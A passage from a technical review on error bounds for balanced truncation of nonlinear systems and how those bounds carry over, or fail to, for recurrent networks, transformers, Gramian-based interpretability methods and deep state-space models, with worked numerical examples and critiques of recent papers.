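The derivative of V₊ contains f(x) + f(x̂), a sum, while the second inequality is about differences. If f is odd, the sum equals f(x) − f(−x̂), and the inequality applies to the pair x and −x̂. The inputs of x and x̂ add up to 2u, which gives

V₊′ ≤ 4|u|² − (2/σ)x₂ᵀv.

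Multiplying the second line by σ² and adding the first cancels the terms with v, and integrating what is left gives ‖y − yᵣ‖ ≤ 2σ‖u‖. Removing the distinct values of σ one at a time gives the sum of these bounds, as in the linear case. Prajna and Sandberg (2005) rely on the same cancellation in *On Model Reduction of Polynomial Dynamical Systems*, and so does Redmann.

Convergence of trajectories allows P and Q to exist. For x′ = −x − x³ + u with output x, both can be ½, as they can for x′ = −x + u. For x′ = x − x³ + u, no positive number works. Both cubic systems are odd, so symmetry doesn't distinguish them. Kawano's example x′ = −x − x² − x³ + u has a controllability Gramian even though the x² term makes it asymmetric. A larger system with such a term can be incrementally stable and still fall outside the theorem. Its reduction error may still be small, but this argument can't bound it.

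### Differential balancing

Checking an inequality for every pair of states is awkward. Differential balancing checks the derivative of f at single states instead. Write J(x) for the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. Kawano looks for constant matrices X and Y with

J(x)X + XJ(x)ᵀ + BBᵀ + εX ≤ 0,

YJ(x) + J(x)ᵀY + CᵀC + εY ≤ 0

for every x, where ≤ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. With ε = 0 these conditions are equivalent to the two for pairs, because f(a) − f(b) is the integral of J along the line from b to a. The error bound is the same. Kawano weakens the symmetry condition, however. The function f only has to be odd about some point, and only on the states where the discarded variables sit at their fixed values.

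Kawano proves that if ε is positive, the system is also incrementally exponentially stable and, for each constant input, has exactly one resting state, which attracts every trajectory. The reduced model has both properties too, because the kept block of Σ satisfies the same inequalities for the reduced equations.

For any one x the conditions are linear in X and Y, which is a kind of problem that standard solvers handle. The trouble is that x ranges over infinitely many states. Take a small recurrent network,

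x′ = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu,

with one variable per neuron. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so it's enough to check the cases where each neuron's slope is either 0 or 1. Ten neurons give 1,024 cases, and thirty give more than a billion. Coarser tests can cover all the cases at once, but they may fail on a network that satisfies the conditions, or return larger values of σᵢ.

Even when the computation succeeds, the result can be a poor explanation. Each balanced variable mixes many neurons, so computing its rate of change requires converting back to the original coordinates and evaluating tanh at every neuron. A reduced model of a thousand-neuron network may therefore have five variables and still contain a thousand tanh functions.

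Because the conditions are inequalities, we can look for solutions with a particular structure, which avoids this problem and also resolves a difficulty that the linear theory left open. Kawano suggests making X and Y block-diagonal, so that each subsystem is reduced separately and the connections between subsystems are preserved. If each block is a single variable, X and Y are diagonal, and balancing only rescales the variables without mixing them. The theorem then bounds the error from deleting individual neurons, in the coordinates people would want to use to interpret the network.

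In the linear example with x₁′ = −x₁ + u, x₂′ = −2x₂ + 0.2u and y = x₁ + 0.2x₂, the diagonal matrices X = Y with entries 10 and 0.0105 (rounded) satisfy the inequalities. The bound on the error from deleting x₂ is therefore about 0.021, only slightly above the true error of 0.020.

Diagonal solutions don't always exist. If a variable would grow on its own, its diagonal entry in J is positive and no diagonal X can work, even if the whole system is stable. For the tanh network, diagonal solutions exist when W shrinks every vector. The simplest one, with the same value for every neuron, is useless because it gives a bound as large as the one for deleting the whole network. A solver would have to find matrices with much smaller entries for the neurons to be deleted, and such matrices may not exist.

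### A large linear part with a small nonlinear part

Many machines are linear except in a few places, such as a joint with friction. Besselink and colleagues split such a system into a large linear part and a small nonlinear part that exchange signals, and they reduce only the linear part. When the nonlinear part is a fixed function without memory, engineers call the system Lur'e-type. *An error bound for model reduction of Lur'e-type systems* (2009) gives a bound for that case that holds for a whole class of nonlinear functions.

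The method requires a number μ such that any change in the nonlinear part's input signal changes its output signal by at most μ times as much. Let γ be the gain of the linear part from the signal it receives from the nonlinear part to the signal it sends back. The method also assumes γμ < 1, so that a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the feedback loop. It doesn't require symmetry.

Let ε be the error bound for the linear part alone, for example from balanced truncation. If all the linear gains equal γ, the bound that Besselink and colleagues derive for the whole system becomes

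ε × [1 + μγ/(1 − γμ)] × [1 + (γ + ε)μ/(1 − (γ + ε)μ)],

provided that (γ + ε)μ is also below 1. The first bracket accounts for how strongly the input drives the loop. The second accounts for the reduction error going round it.

With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the total is 0.04 at μ = 0.5, which is four times the linear error, and 1.1 at μ = 0.9, which is 110 times the linear error. At μ = 0.995 the original system still satisfies the assumption, but there is no guarantee because (γ + ε)μ exceeds 1.

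The bound takes little computation, since it needs only a linear reduction and a few gains, all available before anyone runs the reduced model. Besselink and colleagues point out that computing the reduced model's own gains afterwards gives a tighter bound. The method has two main drawbacks. It excludes functions with unbounded slope, so it can't handle x′ = −x − x³ + u over all states, although that system converges. It also reduces only the linear part, which is fine for a bridge with two dampers but simplifies little in a network with a nonlinear function at every neuron.

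### Polynomial systems

When f is a polynomial, Prajna and Sandberg search for the Gramians by computer. Each condition requires a polynomial to be nonnegative, which is very hard to check in general. But a sum of squares of polynomials is always nonnegative, and a standard kind of optimisation can find such a sum. The test is sound, but it misses nonnegative polynomials that are not sums of squares. The bound is again twice the sum of the discarded values. If the conditions hold only in a region around the resting state, the bound covers inputs too weak to push the state out of that region.

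The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of variables. For a cubic f, the condition on pairs of states leads to a matrix with 45 rows if the system has four variables and about 20,000 rows if it has 100.

Prajna and Sandberg concede that the conditions for pairs are often hard to solve. For many systems they are in fact impossible to solve, because they contain the symmetry condition in disguise. The paper never asks f to be odd. Its second condition, with no input, says that

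(x + x̂)ᵀP⁻¹(f(x) + f(x̂)) ≤ 0

for all x and x̂ in the region. Choose x̂ so close to −x that x + x̂ is a tiny vector d. The condition then forces dᵀP⁻¹(f(x) + f(−x)) to be at most zero, up to smaller terms. The same holds for −d, so the expression must be zero for every direction d, which is possible only if f(−x) = −f(x). A system with a squared term in f therefore has no quadratic solution.

One of the paper's examples, a system with four variables, has such terms. Its linear approximation at rest has Hankel singular values of 1.10, 0.75, 0.15 and 0.00023. By the linear theorem, the error from dropping one variable would be less than a thousandth of the input's size. But when Prajna and Sandberg truncated the nonlinear system this way and applied a slow sine wave of amplitude 2.5, the reduced model behaved quite differently from the original.

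They then computed single-trajectory Gramians from the nonlinear equations, for all states within distance 3 of rest. The values became 1.82, 1.82, 1.67 and 1.21, so none of the variables appears negligible, which is correct. The three-variable model from these Gramians followed the original better, but it has no error bound either. Prajna and Sandberg also propose approximate conditions that are easier to solve because they no longer apply to states that are far apart, but the proof of the bound requires the conditions to hold for those states too.

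### Noise, and inputs that multiply the state

Redmann extends the bound to systems with random noise, where the strength of the noise may depend on the state and the input. Inputs may also multiply functions of the state, through a term G(x)u. The bound on the error is

2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ) × ‖u‖ × exp(‖ũ‖²/2δ²),

where ũ contains only the inputs that multiply the state and δ is a parameter in the definition of the Gramians. (Redmann also allows a weighting of the inputs, left out here.) The functions f and G and the noise term must all be odd, and trajectories must converge strongly enough to outweigh the noise. Error size here means a root mean square over the noise, so a single noisy run can do worse.

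The exponential factor is 1 when no inputs multiply the state, but otherwise it can make the bound too large to be useful. If ‖ũ‖² = 10 and δ = 1, the factor is about 150. If the Gramians exist only for δ = 0.5, it is about 500 million. Inputs to a gated recurrent network act roughly like these multiplying inputs, because one signal scales another.

Redmann also defines simplified Gramians, which compare each trajectory only with zero. They are enough to find directions that carry little of the state, but Redmann states that proving the error bound requires the full conditions on pairs. The symmetry condition also excludes some stable systems. In one of Redmann's examples, cubic damping outweighs noise whose strength grows with the square of the state, but the error bound doesn't apply because x² isn't odd.

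### Quadratic-bilinear systems

Until July 2026 balanced truncation had no error bound for quadratic-bilinear systems, which contain products of two state variables and products of a state variable with an input. They matter beyond their own class because adding variables turns many other systems into this form. With z = x², for example, x′ = −x − x³ + u becomes

x′ = −x − xz + u,  z′ = −2z − 2z² + 2xu.

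The methods above don't apply to systems with squared terms, because these terms aren't odd functions and can prevent convergence. For example, a trajectory of x′ = −x + x² that starts at 2 reaches infinity after about 0.7 time units.

Redmann (2026), in *Tree-based solution representations for quadratic bilinear systems*, writes the solution as an infinite series. Its first term ignores the quadratic part, and each later term feeds products of earlier terms back in. Binary trees keep track of which terms were multiplied. If the series converges, Gramians defined from it lead to a bound on the output error at every moment of the run:

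|y(t) − ŷ(t)| ≤ √E × √F.

E depends only on the matrices of the full and the reduced model, and F only on the input and the length of the run. The method doesn't need symmetry.

It does need weak inputs or short runs. Suppose that the same input enters everywhere and that its magnitude never exceeds c. A sufficient condition for F to be finite over a run of length T is

exp(2c²T) × c²T² < 2.

This condition allows runs of about 0.7 time units for c = 1 and about 12 for c = 0.1, though it may be stricter than necessary. The Gramians must also exist, which Redmann proves when the quadratic term and the system's response to its input are small enough together.

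To use this bound, an engineer has to build a reduced model and compute E for it. The linear bound lets the engineer choose r from the list of Hankel singular values, but this one doesn't yet, because E contains terms that don't explicitly involve the discarded values. Redmann calls it an open question whether the bound is small when the discarded values are small.

### Recurrent networks and memory

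These theorems fit recurrent networks most directly, because a recurrent network processes a sequence by updating a state. Feedforward networks and transformers have a different structure and need separate treatment. However, a recurrent network that stores information in the obvious way violates the first condition.

A network can remember indefinitely whether its last input pulse was positive or negative by having two stable resting states, one for each sign, as x′ = x − x³ + u does. Under Kawano's conditions, a network has only one resting state for each constant input, including zero, so once the pulses stop it returns to the same state whatever happened before. No network that stores a bit indefinitely in this way can satisfy the conditions, however good the algorithm for finding Gramians is.

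A convergent system can have a memory that fades, but the bound gets worse as the memory gets longer. One example is a single neuron that excites itself, x′ = −x + w tanh(x) + u, with output x. For w between 0 and 1, its smallest σ is 1/(2(1 − w)), so the bound for deleting it is ‖u‖/(1 − w). Near zero, its state decays at rate 1 − w. With w = 0.9, the memory lasts about 10 time units and the bound is 10‖u‖. With w = 0.99, the memory lasts about 100 time units and the bound is 100‖u‖. At w = 2, the neuron has stable resting states at about ±1.915, and there is no bound.

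The bound of 100‖u‖ is accurate for very weak, steady inputs, for which the neuron behaves like a linear system, but it is far too large for strong ones. Because tanh never exceeds 1, a steady input of 100 produces an output of only about 101. A single σ has to cover both cases, so the steepest slope determines it.

One might instead certify the network around each stored memory separately. In x′ = x − x³ + u, trajectories approach each other as long as the state stays above 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. A state that starts at 1 stays in this range if the input never falls below −0.38. The certificate would therefore cover only inputs too weak to change the stored memory. The system also isn't symmetric around the resting state x = 1, because substituting z = x − 1 turns the right-hand side into −2z − 3z² − z³ + u, and the squared term isn't odd.

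### Testing tanh and ReLU for symmetry

The function tanh is odd, so x′ = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu passes the symmetry test for every matrix W. Trained networks usually have biases, which are constants added to each neuron, and adding a nonzero bias b makes the system asymmetric. Redmann treats such constants as part of the input, which makes the system odd again. But the bias then counts towards ‖u‖, and the size of a constant input grows with the square root of the running time. Over 10,000 time units, a bias of size 0.1 adds an input of size 10, and the error bound rises accordingly.

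ReLU fails the test because it is not odd. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, and for an odd function the sum would be 0. Adding a constant or choosing another centre of symmetry doesn't help, because ReLU is flat on one side and rises without limit on the other. A recurrent ReLU network can be incrementally stable, for example when W shrinks every nonzero vector, but the bound of twice the discarded sum is still unproved for it.

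The Lur'e-type bound applies to such a network because ReLU's slope never exceeds 1 and the method doesn't require symmetry. Biases can be included because they shift the function without changing its slopes. But the reduced model keeps every ReLU. If the aim is to delete neurons, incremental stability still allows an a posteriori bound. This bound comes from running the reduced network and recording v, the rate at which the deleted neurons would have moved away from zero. The reduced network's trajectory is a trajectory of the full network with −v as an extra disturbance, so the output error is at most the size of v times the full network's gain from such disturbances to differences in output. The bound holds only for the input used in that run.

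## What happens when these methods are applied to ordinary neural networks?

Feedforward networks and transformers have no state that evolves over time, but their activations change from layer to layer. We can therefore treat depth as time and write

h_ℓ = f_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

where h₀ is the input, h_L is the output, and f_ℓ is the function that layer ℓ computes. For a transformer, h_ℓ contains the residual stream at every token position. A simplified network drops some directions of h_ℓ along the way, and the question is how far this can move h_L.

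Several assumptions of the linear theory change. Each layer has its own weights, so each layer needs its own pair of Gramians. The input arrives once, as the initial state, instead of at every step. The run also ends after L steps, so the sums that define the Gramians are always finite and the system no longer has to be stable. For example, a system that doubles its state at every step has no finite error bound over an unlimited run, but over 12 steps it multiplies an error by at most 4,096.

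If every layer were linear, these changes would make the problem easier. The whole network would be one matrix, the product of its layers' matrices. At any layer, the controllability Gramian would come from the layers before it and the observability Gramian from the layers after it. Balancing the two and keeping r directions would give a worst-case error of exactly σᵣ₊₁ per unit of input, the smallest error possible with r directions, where σᵣ₊₁ is the (r+1)th largest singular value of the product.

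Real layers are nonlinear. The usual activation functions in transformers, such as GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), are also not odd, so the bounds for odd systems don't apply either. The remaining approach is cruder and involves estimating the most that each layer can amplify an error.

### How errors add up over layers

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a matrix, it is the largest singular value. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) collect the basic rules in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants, and the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants.

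A bound on the error of a simplified network takes one more step. Let g_ℓ be its layers and ĥ_ℓ its activations on the same input. Adding and subtracting f_ℓ(ĥ_{ℓ−1}) gives

h_ℓ − ĥ_ℓ = [f_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) − f_ℓ(ĥ_{ℓ−1})] + [f_ℓ(ĥ_{ℓ−1}) − g_ℓ(ĥ_{ℓ−1})].

The first bracket compares one layer on two inputs, so it is at most K_ℓ times the error so far, where K_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of f_ℓ. The second compares two layers on one input. Call its largest size over the domain the local error ε_ℓ. The error starts at zero, and applying this step L times gives

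‖h_L − ĥ_L‖ ≤ ε₁K₂K₃⋯K_L + ε₂K₃⋯K_L + … + ε_L.

The total error is at most the sum of the local errors, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later layers.

Suppose a simplification causes an error of 0.01 after the first of 12 layers, and each of the other 11 can amplify an error by at most 1.5. The rule then guarantees only that the output error is at most 0.01 × 1.5¹¹ ≈ 0.865. Small changes in the amplification make a large difference:

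| Amplification per layer | Bound if only the first layer has an error of 0.01 | Bound if all 12 layers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1.1 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.865 | 2.57 |
| 2.0 | 20.5 | 41 |

This rule uses local errors measured on the simplified network's activations. Researchers more often measure them on the original network's activations, for example when they test how well a transcoder imitates an MLP. This also gives a valid bound, but the constants must then come from the simplified layers, because the derivation adds and subtracts g_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) instead.

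Mixing the two versions can give a false bound. For example, an original network might have two layers that both pass on a number between 0 and 1 unchanged. The first simplified layer adds 0.01. The second computes h + 100·ReLU(h − 1), which matches the original second layer on every activation the original network produces. Combining the local errors on those activations (0.01 and 0) with the original layers' constants (1 and 1) gives a bound of 0.01. But at x = 1 the second simplified layer receives 1.01 and outputs 2.01, so the error is 1.01. Using the second simplified layer's constant, 101, gives a correct bound of exactly 1.01.

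Even a sound version can be very loose, because it assumes that the error always points in the direction each layer amplifies most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they shrink every error to 0.75 of its size, but each layer's constant is 1.5, so the product is 2.25. After six such pairs, the true factor is 0.18 and the bound is 130. Computing the exact constant of a whole network is hard in general, so people often use the product instead.

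### Residual connections and normalisation

A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, giving x + φ(x). By the rule for sums, its constant is at most 1 plus that of φ, so a block with a constant of 0.5 produces the factor of 1.5 used above. If φ(x) = −0.5x, the connection actually halves errors, but the rule still gives 1.5. Because the rule always adds 1, it can never show that errors shrink as they pass through a residual network.

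Activation functions matter less. Luo and colleagues give a Lipschitz constant of 1 for ReLU and tanh and about 1.13 for GELU. Over 12 layers, the GELU constant multiplies to a factor of about 4.3.

Layer normalisation divides an activation vector by its typical size (the root mean square of its entries, after subtracting their mean). A vector of typical size s therefore has its errors multiplied by up to 1/s, which is enormous for vectors near zero. Implementations add a small number such as 10⁻⁵ under the square root, and this limits the factor to about 316. A restricted domain helps a lot here. If someone can prove that every vector reaching the layer has a typical size of at least 10, the factor is at most 0.1, and normalisation reduces errors. (Learned scaling weights multiply both figures.)

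### Attention

An attention head computes a score for each token position by multiplying two vectors derived from the activations. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of further vectors. Softmax does not amplify errors, since its Lipschitz constant is ½ according to Luo and colleagues, who correct the value of 1 in earlier papers. The scores are harder to bound because they multiply activations by each other.

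*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, in any of the usual norms. The proof uses a position whose vector is zero, where the derivative grows with the variance of the vectors at the other positions. For example, three positions could hold the numbers s, 10 and −10, with the first position scoring each number by multiplying it by s. At s = 0, all scores are zero, the weights are equal and the output is 0. At s = 0.1, the scores for 10 and −10 are 1 and −1 and the output is about 5.8, so the head has amplified the change by a factor of 58. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, changing s from 0 to 0.01 moves the output by about 57.5, a factor of 5,750.

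Limiting the size of the inputs makes attention's Lipschitz constant finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that on any bounded set of inputs the constant grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens, and that this growth rate is accurate for sequences of reasonable length. Most current transformers normalise the inputs just before attention, which limits their size, so the two steps together have a finite constant.

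The Lipschitz bound for an attention head is large, though. Luo and colleagues quote an explicit formula for it from Castin and colleagues. With the dimensions of GPT-2 small (1,024 tokens and query and key vectors of 64 entries) and weight matrices assumed to have norm 1, the formula gives about 57 if no token vector is longer than 1. But a normalised vector in that model has 768 entries and a length of about 28, which raises the result to about 10,600. Multiplying such numbers over 12 layers produces a vacuous bound.

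Finer bounds use the attention weights. If nearly all the weight is on one token, small changes in the scores hardly affect the weights. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) builds this into a bound, which was tighter than earlier ones across the heads and layers of ViT-L, an image transformer, when tested on 5,000 images. But *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) points out that softmax becomes insensitive only when the concentration is extreme. For two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the sensitivity is still 36% of its maximum.

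These bounds also describe the attention weights at particular inputs. A certificate needs the largest value over a region that contains the activations of both the original and simplified networks. One can enlarge this region layer by layer, using the error bound so far to limit how far apart the two networks' activations can be. If the errors grow quickly, so do the regions and the constants.

### Training for a small constant

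Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to build transformers with small Lipschitz constants. They removed layer normalisation, rescaled the attention scores, and replaced each residual step with a weighted average of x and block(x), which has a constant of 1 whenever the block does. They also capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step.

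A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required loosening the caps until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴. At that bound, an input error of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, is only guaranteed to produce an output error of at most 10²⁴⁸.

The true sensitivity is probably far below this bound. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues take the smaller activations as a sign that their bound is loose, though a batch of activations can't prove a tighter one.

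Small networks have lower bounds. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Two small image classifiers, which Newhouse and colleagues trained differently, both had about 45% accuracy but had bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, so a much lower bound doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. These bounds need to be compared with the gaps between logits, because dividing every logit by ten shrinks both tenfold and leaves the top token just as easy to change.

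### Gramians at a single input

The composition rule treats all directions in a layer alike, whereas Gramians show which ones matter. Several recent papers use Gramians, or closely related quantities, to analyse networks. The simplest way to get a Gramian for a nonlinear network is to linearise it, which means replacing it with its derivative at one input.

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) stacks all hidden neurons into one vector and defines two matrices. B contains the derivative of each neuron with respect to the input, and C contains the derivative of the output with respect to each neuron in the last hidden layer, with zeros for earlier layers. The paper uses BBᵀ and CᵀC as the two Gramians and takes the square roots of the eigenvalues of their product as Hankel singular values. It then scores each neuron by its share in the eigenvectors.

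With these definitions, the Hankel singular values are the singular values of CB, the derivative of the output with respect to the input. They measure how sensitive the network is at that point, regardless of what happens inside it. Moon's first example, a network with one input, two layers of two neurons, and one output, has one Hankel singular value, 0.288.

The neuron scores don't reliably show how much each neuron affects the output. With only one input, the eigenvector is proportional to B, so the scores rank neurons only by how strongly they respond to the input. A first-layer neuron with a large enough input weight would get the highest score even if it had no outgoing connections and so could not affect the output. Moon calls one second-layer neuron "almost irrelevant" to the main pathway because it has less than 1% of the total score, but removing its contribution would change the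 derivative from 0.288 to 0.320, or by 11%.

The second example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and two outputs. Its leading value is 0.198 at the input (0.3, −0.2). Moon reports 0.060 at (−2, −2), where many neurons are nearly inactive, though the weights printed in the paper give about 0.033 there. Either way, the analysis at one input gives little information about the other. Moon suggests directions with small values as candidates for pruning, but does not measure the effect of removing them or prove a bound on it.

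### Why a linearisation needs a remainder bound

Near an input x₀ we can write

f(x) = f(x₀) + J(x₀)(x − x₀) + R(x),

where J is the derivative and R, the remainder, is whatever the linear model misses. The derivative at x₀ doesn't limit R anywhere else. For the toy neuron 100·ReLU(x − 0.99), whose derivative is zero at x₀ = 0.5, the remainder at x = 1 is the whole output.

A limit on how fast the derivative J can change limits the remainder R. If J changes by at most M per unit of distance, then ‖R(x)‖ ≤ ½M‖x − x₀‖². Suppose M = 1 and a reduced linear model approximates J with an error of 0.01 per unit of distance. Within a distance of 0.1, the total error is at most 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.006. Within a distance of 1, it is at most 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. Nearly all of that bound comes from the remainder, so choosing better directions would hardly reduce it. For a ReLU network, R is zero as long as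 no neuron switches on or off, so a certificate can instead prove that no neuron switches. A later section describes proofs that bound the remainder for attention.

Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* gives an extreme example of a linear model that is valid at only one point. Golden freezes the attention weights, normalisation factors and activation gates at their values for one input, which leaves a linear map. For models with up to 14 billion parameters, this map reproduces the output at that input with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, but Golden states that it fails even for nearby inputs. This is because freezing part of a function can give the resulting map the wrong slope. For example, if we write x² as x·x and freeze the first factor at 3, the resulting map 3x is exact at x = 3, but its slope there is 3 instead of 6.

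Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, use true derivatives and test them by intervention. They track the residual stream at the last token of a prompt. Freezing the other positions introduces no error, because in GPT-2 earlier positions don't depend on later ones. For each prompt, they linearise every layer and project the result onto 32 dimensions. One of these is a concept direction, such as the difference between the average activations for toxic and non-toxic text. The others are directions in which a push along the concept direction changes the activations of later layers.

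This surrogate predicts how much a small push at each layer would shift the final concept score. Nettasinghe and Joseph compared the predictions with actual pushes in the full model on ten classification tasks. The average correlation between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.68 for GPT-2, 0.74 for GPT-2-medium and 0.997 for GPT-2-large. They also used the surrogate to spread a push over several layers. In GPT-2-large, pushing equally at every layer generally took more energy than the surrogate's allocation to reach the same shift, often two to five times as much.

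These predictions match the effects of a real intervention well, which is more than most explanations offer. But they have no error bound, and a correlation can't provide one, because it would be the same if every predicted effect were half its true size. The profiles are averages over prompts, so individual prompts may deviate from them. Nettasinghe and Joseph call the surrogate "deliberately local". Pushing the last token's activations slightly along one direction is a much smaller change than switching to another prompt.

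### Gramians averaged over data

Averaging over many inputs avoids the dependence on a single point. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) replaces each layer's controllability Gramian with the covariance of the layer's activations over a dataset, and its observability Gramian with the average of JᵀJ, where J is the derivative of the logits with respect to that layer. The method then keeps enough directions to retain 99.99% of the sum of the combined matrix's eigenvalues.

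For a classifier of handwritten digits with four layers of 256 neurons, this method keeps 277 of 1,024 directions. Projecting the activations onto them lowers accuracy from 96.6% to 96.0%. For a larger classifier of small photographs, it keeps 1,339 of 4,608 directions, and accuracy falls from 54.45% to 53.71%. Deleting whole neurons until the layers have the same widths lowers accuracy much further, to 34.5% and 11.4%, where guessing would give about 10%. As in the two-variable linear example, simplifying in the more readable coordinates, here individual neurons, causes more error.

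Hamadouche and Hussain get their main results by training new networks with the reduced widths. These reach 95.45% and 54.44% accuracy with 73% and 83% fewer parameters, respectively. They are useful small classifiers, but they don't explain the original networks, because a new network with similar accuracy may make different predictions. The choice of directions also seems to matter less once training resumes. On the photographs, the network with deleted neurons recovered to 55.22% after further training, slightly better than the balanced design.

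Hamadouche and Hussain state that they have no worst-case bound. The reason is that their method relies on covariance, which is an average, so rare events barely affect it. Suppose one hidden direction carries the output of the steeper toy neuron, 10,000·ReLU(x − 0.9999), to its own logit, while another direction with a variance of 1 feeds a second logit. The neuron's variance is about 0.00003, below the threshold of 0.01%, so the method drops it and the worst-case error is 1. Hamadouche and Hussain used 2,000 samples for the digits. A covariance estimated from that many random inputs would probably show no variance from the neuron.

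*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) combines activations and derivatives in the same way for transformers, computing J for the outputs relevant to one task. Schiffman calls the leading directions, taken together, an algorithmic core, and notes that the calculation would reduce to balanced truncation for a linear system.

The methods of Schiffman and of Hamadouche and Hussain choose directions similarly to balanced truncation, but they discard the rest of the state differently. They project orthogonally onto the directions they keep, whereas balanced truncation uses a projection that disturbs the output as little as possible. For example, suppose two activations a and b each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the output is a. Balanced truncation reproduces the output exactly with one direction. Orthogonal projection onto the same direction gives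 0.55a + 0.50b, which is close to a on typical data, where a and b are nearly equal. But for a = 1 and b = −1, it gives 0.06 instead of 1.

Schiffman tests each core by keeping only that core and by removing only that core. In each of three small transformers that had learned to predict a random process with four states, keeping only 3 of the 64 dimensions preserved the full accuracy of 74.8%, and removing those 3 reduced it to about 25%, which is chance. In six language models with up to 32 billion parameters, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. After the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reversing that direction in one model lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

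For indirect object identification, a core at the final token, with 7 to 21 dimensions, was enough to preserve the behaviour. Removing it left the behaviour largely intact, however, so the models must also carry the same information elsewhere. Schiffman then extracted cores at two token positions, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. On sentences with new names and new wording, keeping only these cores preserved the behaviour, and removing them brought performance close to chance.

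These tests on fresh prompts are stronger evidence than a score on the data used to find the core, but they are still measurements. Schiffman notes that nothing guarantees that a core will be small or work on other inputs. For the language models, the score also could not be used to certify an error bound, because it depends only on the order of the logit gaps. It is the probability that the model ranks a plural prompt above a singular one (or makes the equivalent comparison for names). Dividing every gap by 100 would not change the score, so even a perfect score on every possible prompt would not limit δ.

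## Do the bounds survive in networks built from linear state-space layers?

Deep state-space models match the linear theory more closely than any other common kind of network. They process sequences such as text or audio, and each of their layers contains a recurrence

x_k = Ax_{k−1} + Bu_k,  y_k = Cx_k + Du_k,

where k counts the tokens, u_k is the layer's input at token k, and x_k is its state. In the architectures known as S4 and S5, the four matrices stay fixed after training, and the state starts at zero. Designers usually parametrise A so that the recurrence is stable. These are the assumptions of the theorem of Enns and Glover, which has a discrete-time form with the same bound.

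The layers are also small enough to balance exactly. In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) found that the whole reduction of a layer took under 0.1 seconds for 128 state variables and about 3 seconds for 512.

The nonlinear parts of the network lie between the recurrences. A typical layer passes y_k through an activation function, adds the layer's input back through a residual connection, and normalises.

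### What the theorem guarantees for one layer

If a reduced layer receives the same input as the original, the classical bound of twice the sum of the discarded Hankel singular values applies to its output. For example, if that sum is 0.01 and the input has 4,096 tokens of size at most 1, the error at any token is at most 1.28.

In a network with several reduced layers, only the first is sure to receive the same input as the layer it replaces. The theorem does not bound how much the activation functions, normalisation and later recurrences change the first layer's error.

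Even the bound for one layer is often too large to be useful, because ordinary training doesn't produce singular values that decay quickly. Ezoe and Sato (2024), in *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers*, applied balanced truncation to a trained network that classifies IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. It had four layers, each with 16 separate recurrences of 128 variables, and very few of the singular values were small. Cutting each recurrence to 64 variables reduced the network's accuracy from 82.2% to 50.1%, which is chance level. Retraining restored the accuracy, and a version with 8 variables per recurrence reached 84.1%. Like the retrained classifiers of Hamadouche and Hussain, the retrained network doesn't explain the original.

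Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, instead change the training by adding the sum of all layers' Hankel singular values to the loss, which pushes most of the values towards zero. They then truncate every layer without retraining. The table shows test accuracy after removing 80% of the state variables.

| Task | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
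|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, read pixel by pixel | 21.1% | 81.4% |
| Handwritten digits, read pixel by pixel | 11.1% | 98.9% |
| IMDb reviews | 51.3% | 87.0% |
| Deciding whether a path connects two points in a large image | 50.2% | 54.0% |

The penalty doesn't help enough on the last task, although accuracy there is 87.7% after a 60% cut, compared with 50% for guessing. Schwerdtner and colleagues note that their method can't help with a network already trained without the penalty, because linear changes of coordinates don't alter Hankel singular values.

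These methods set the size of each layer by keeping a fixed share of its singular values, such as 99% of their sum, but this doesn't hold the error to a fixed tolerance. If a layer's values add up to 50, the discarded 1% adds up to 0.5. The error bound is twice that sum, so it allows an error as large as the input.

Chahine and colleagues truncate during training. On the photographs, a network that shrank from 384 state variables per layer to about 93 reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a network that had about 93 from the start and 86.5% for the full network. The method relies on unimportant directions staying unimportant for the rest of training. Chahine and colleagues prove that each singular value can change only a little in one training step, but their evidence that the ranking stays stable is empirical. The theorem covers each truncation at the moment it happens. Training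 then continues, so the final small network is not an approximation of a finished larger one.

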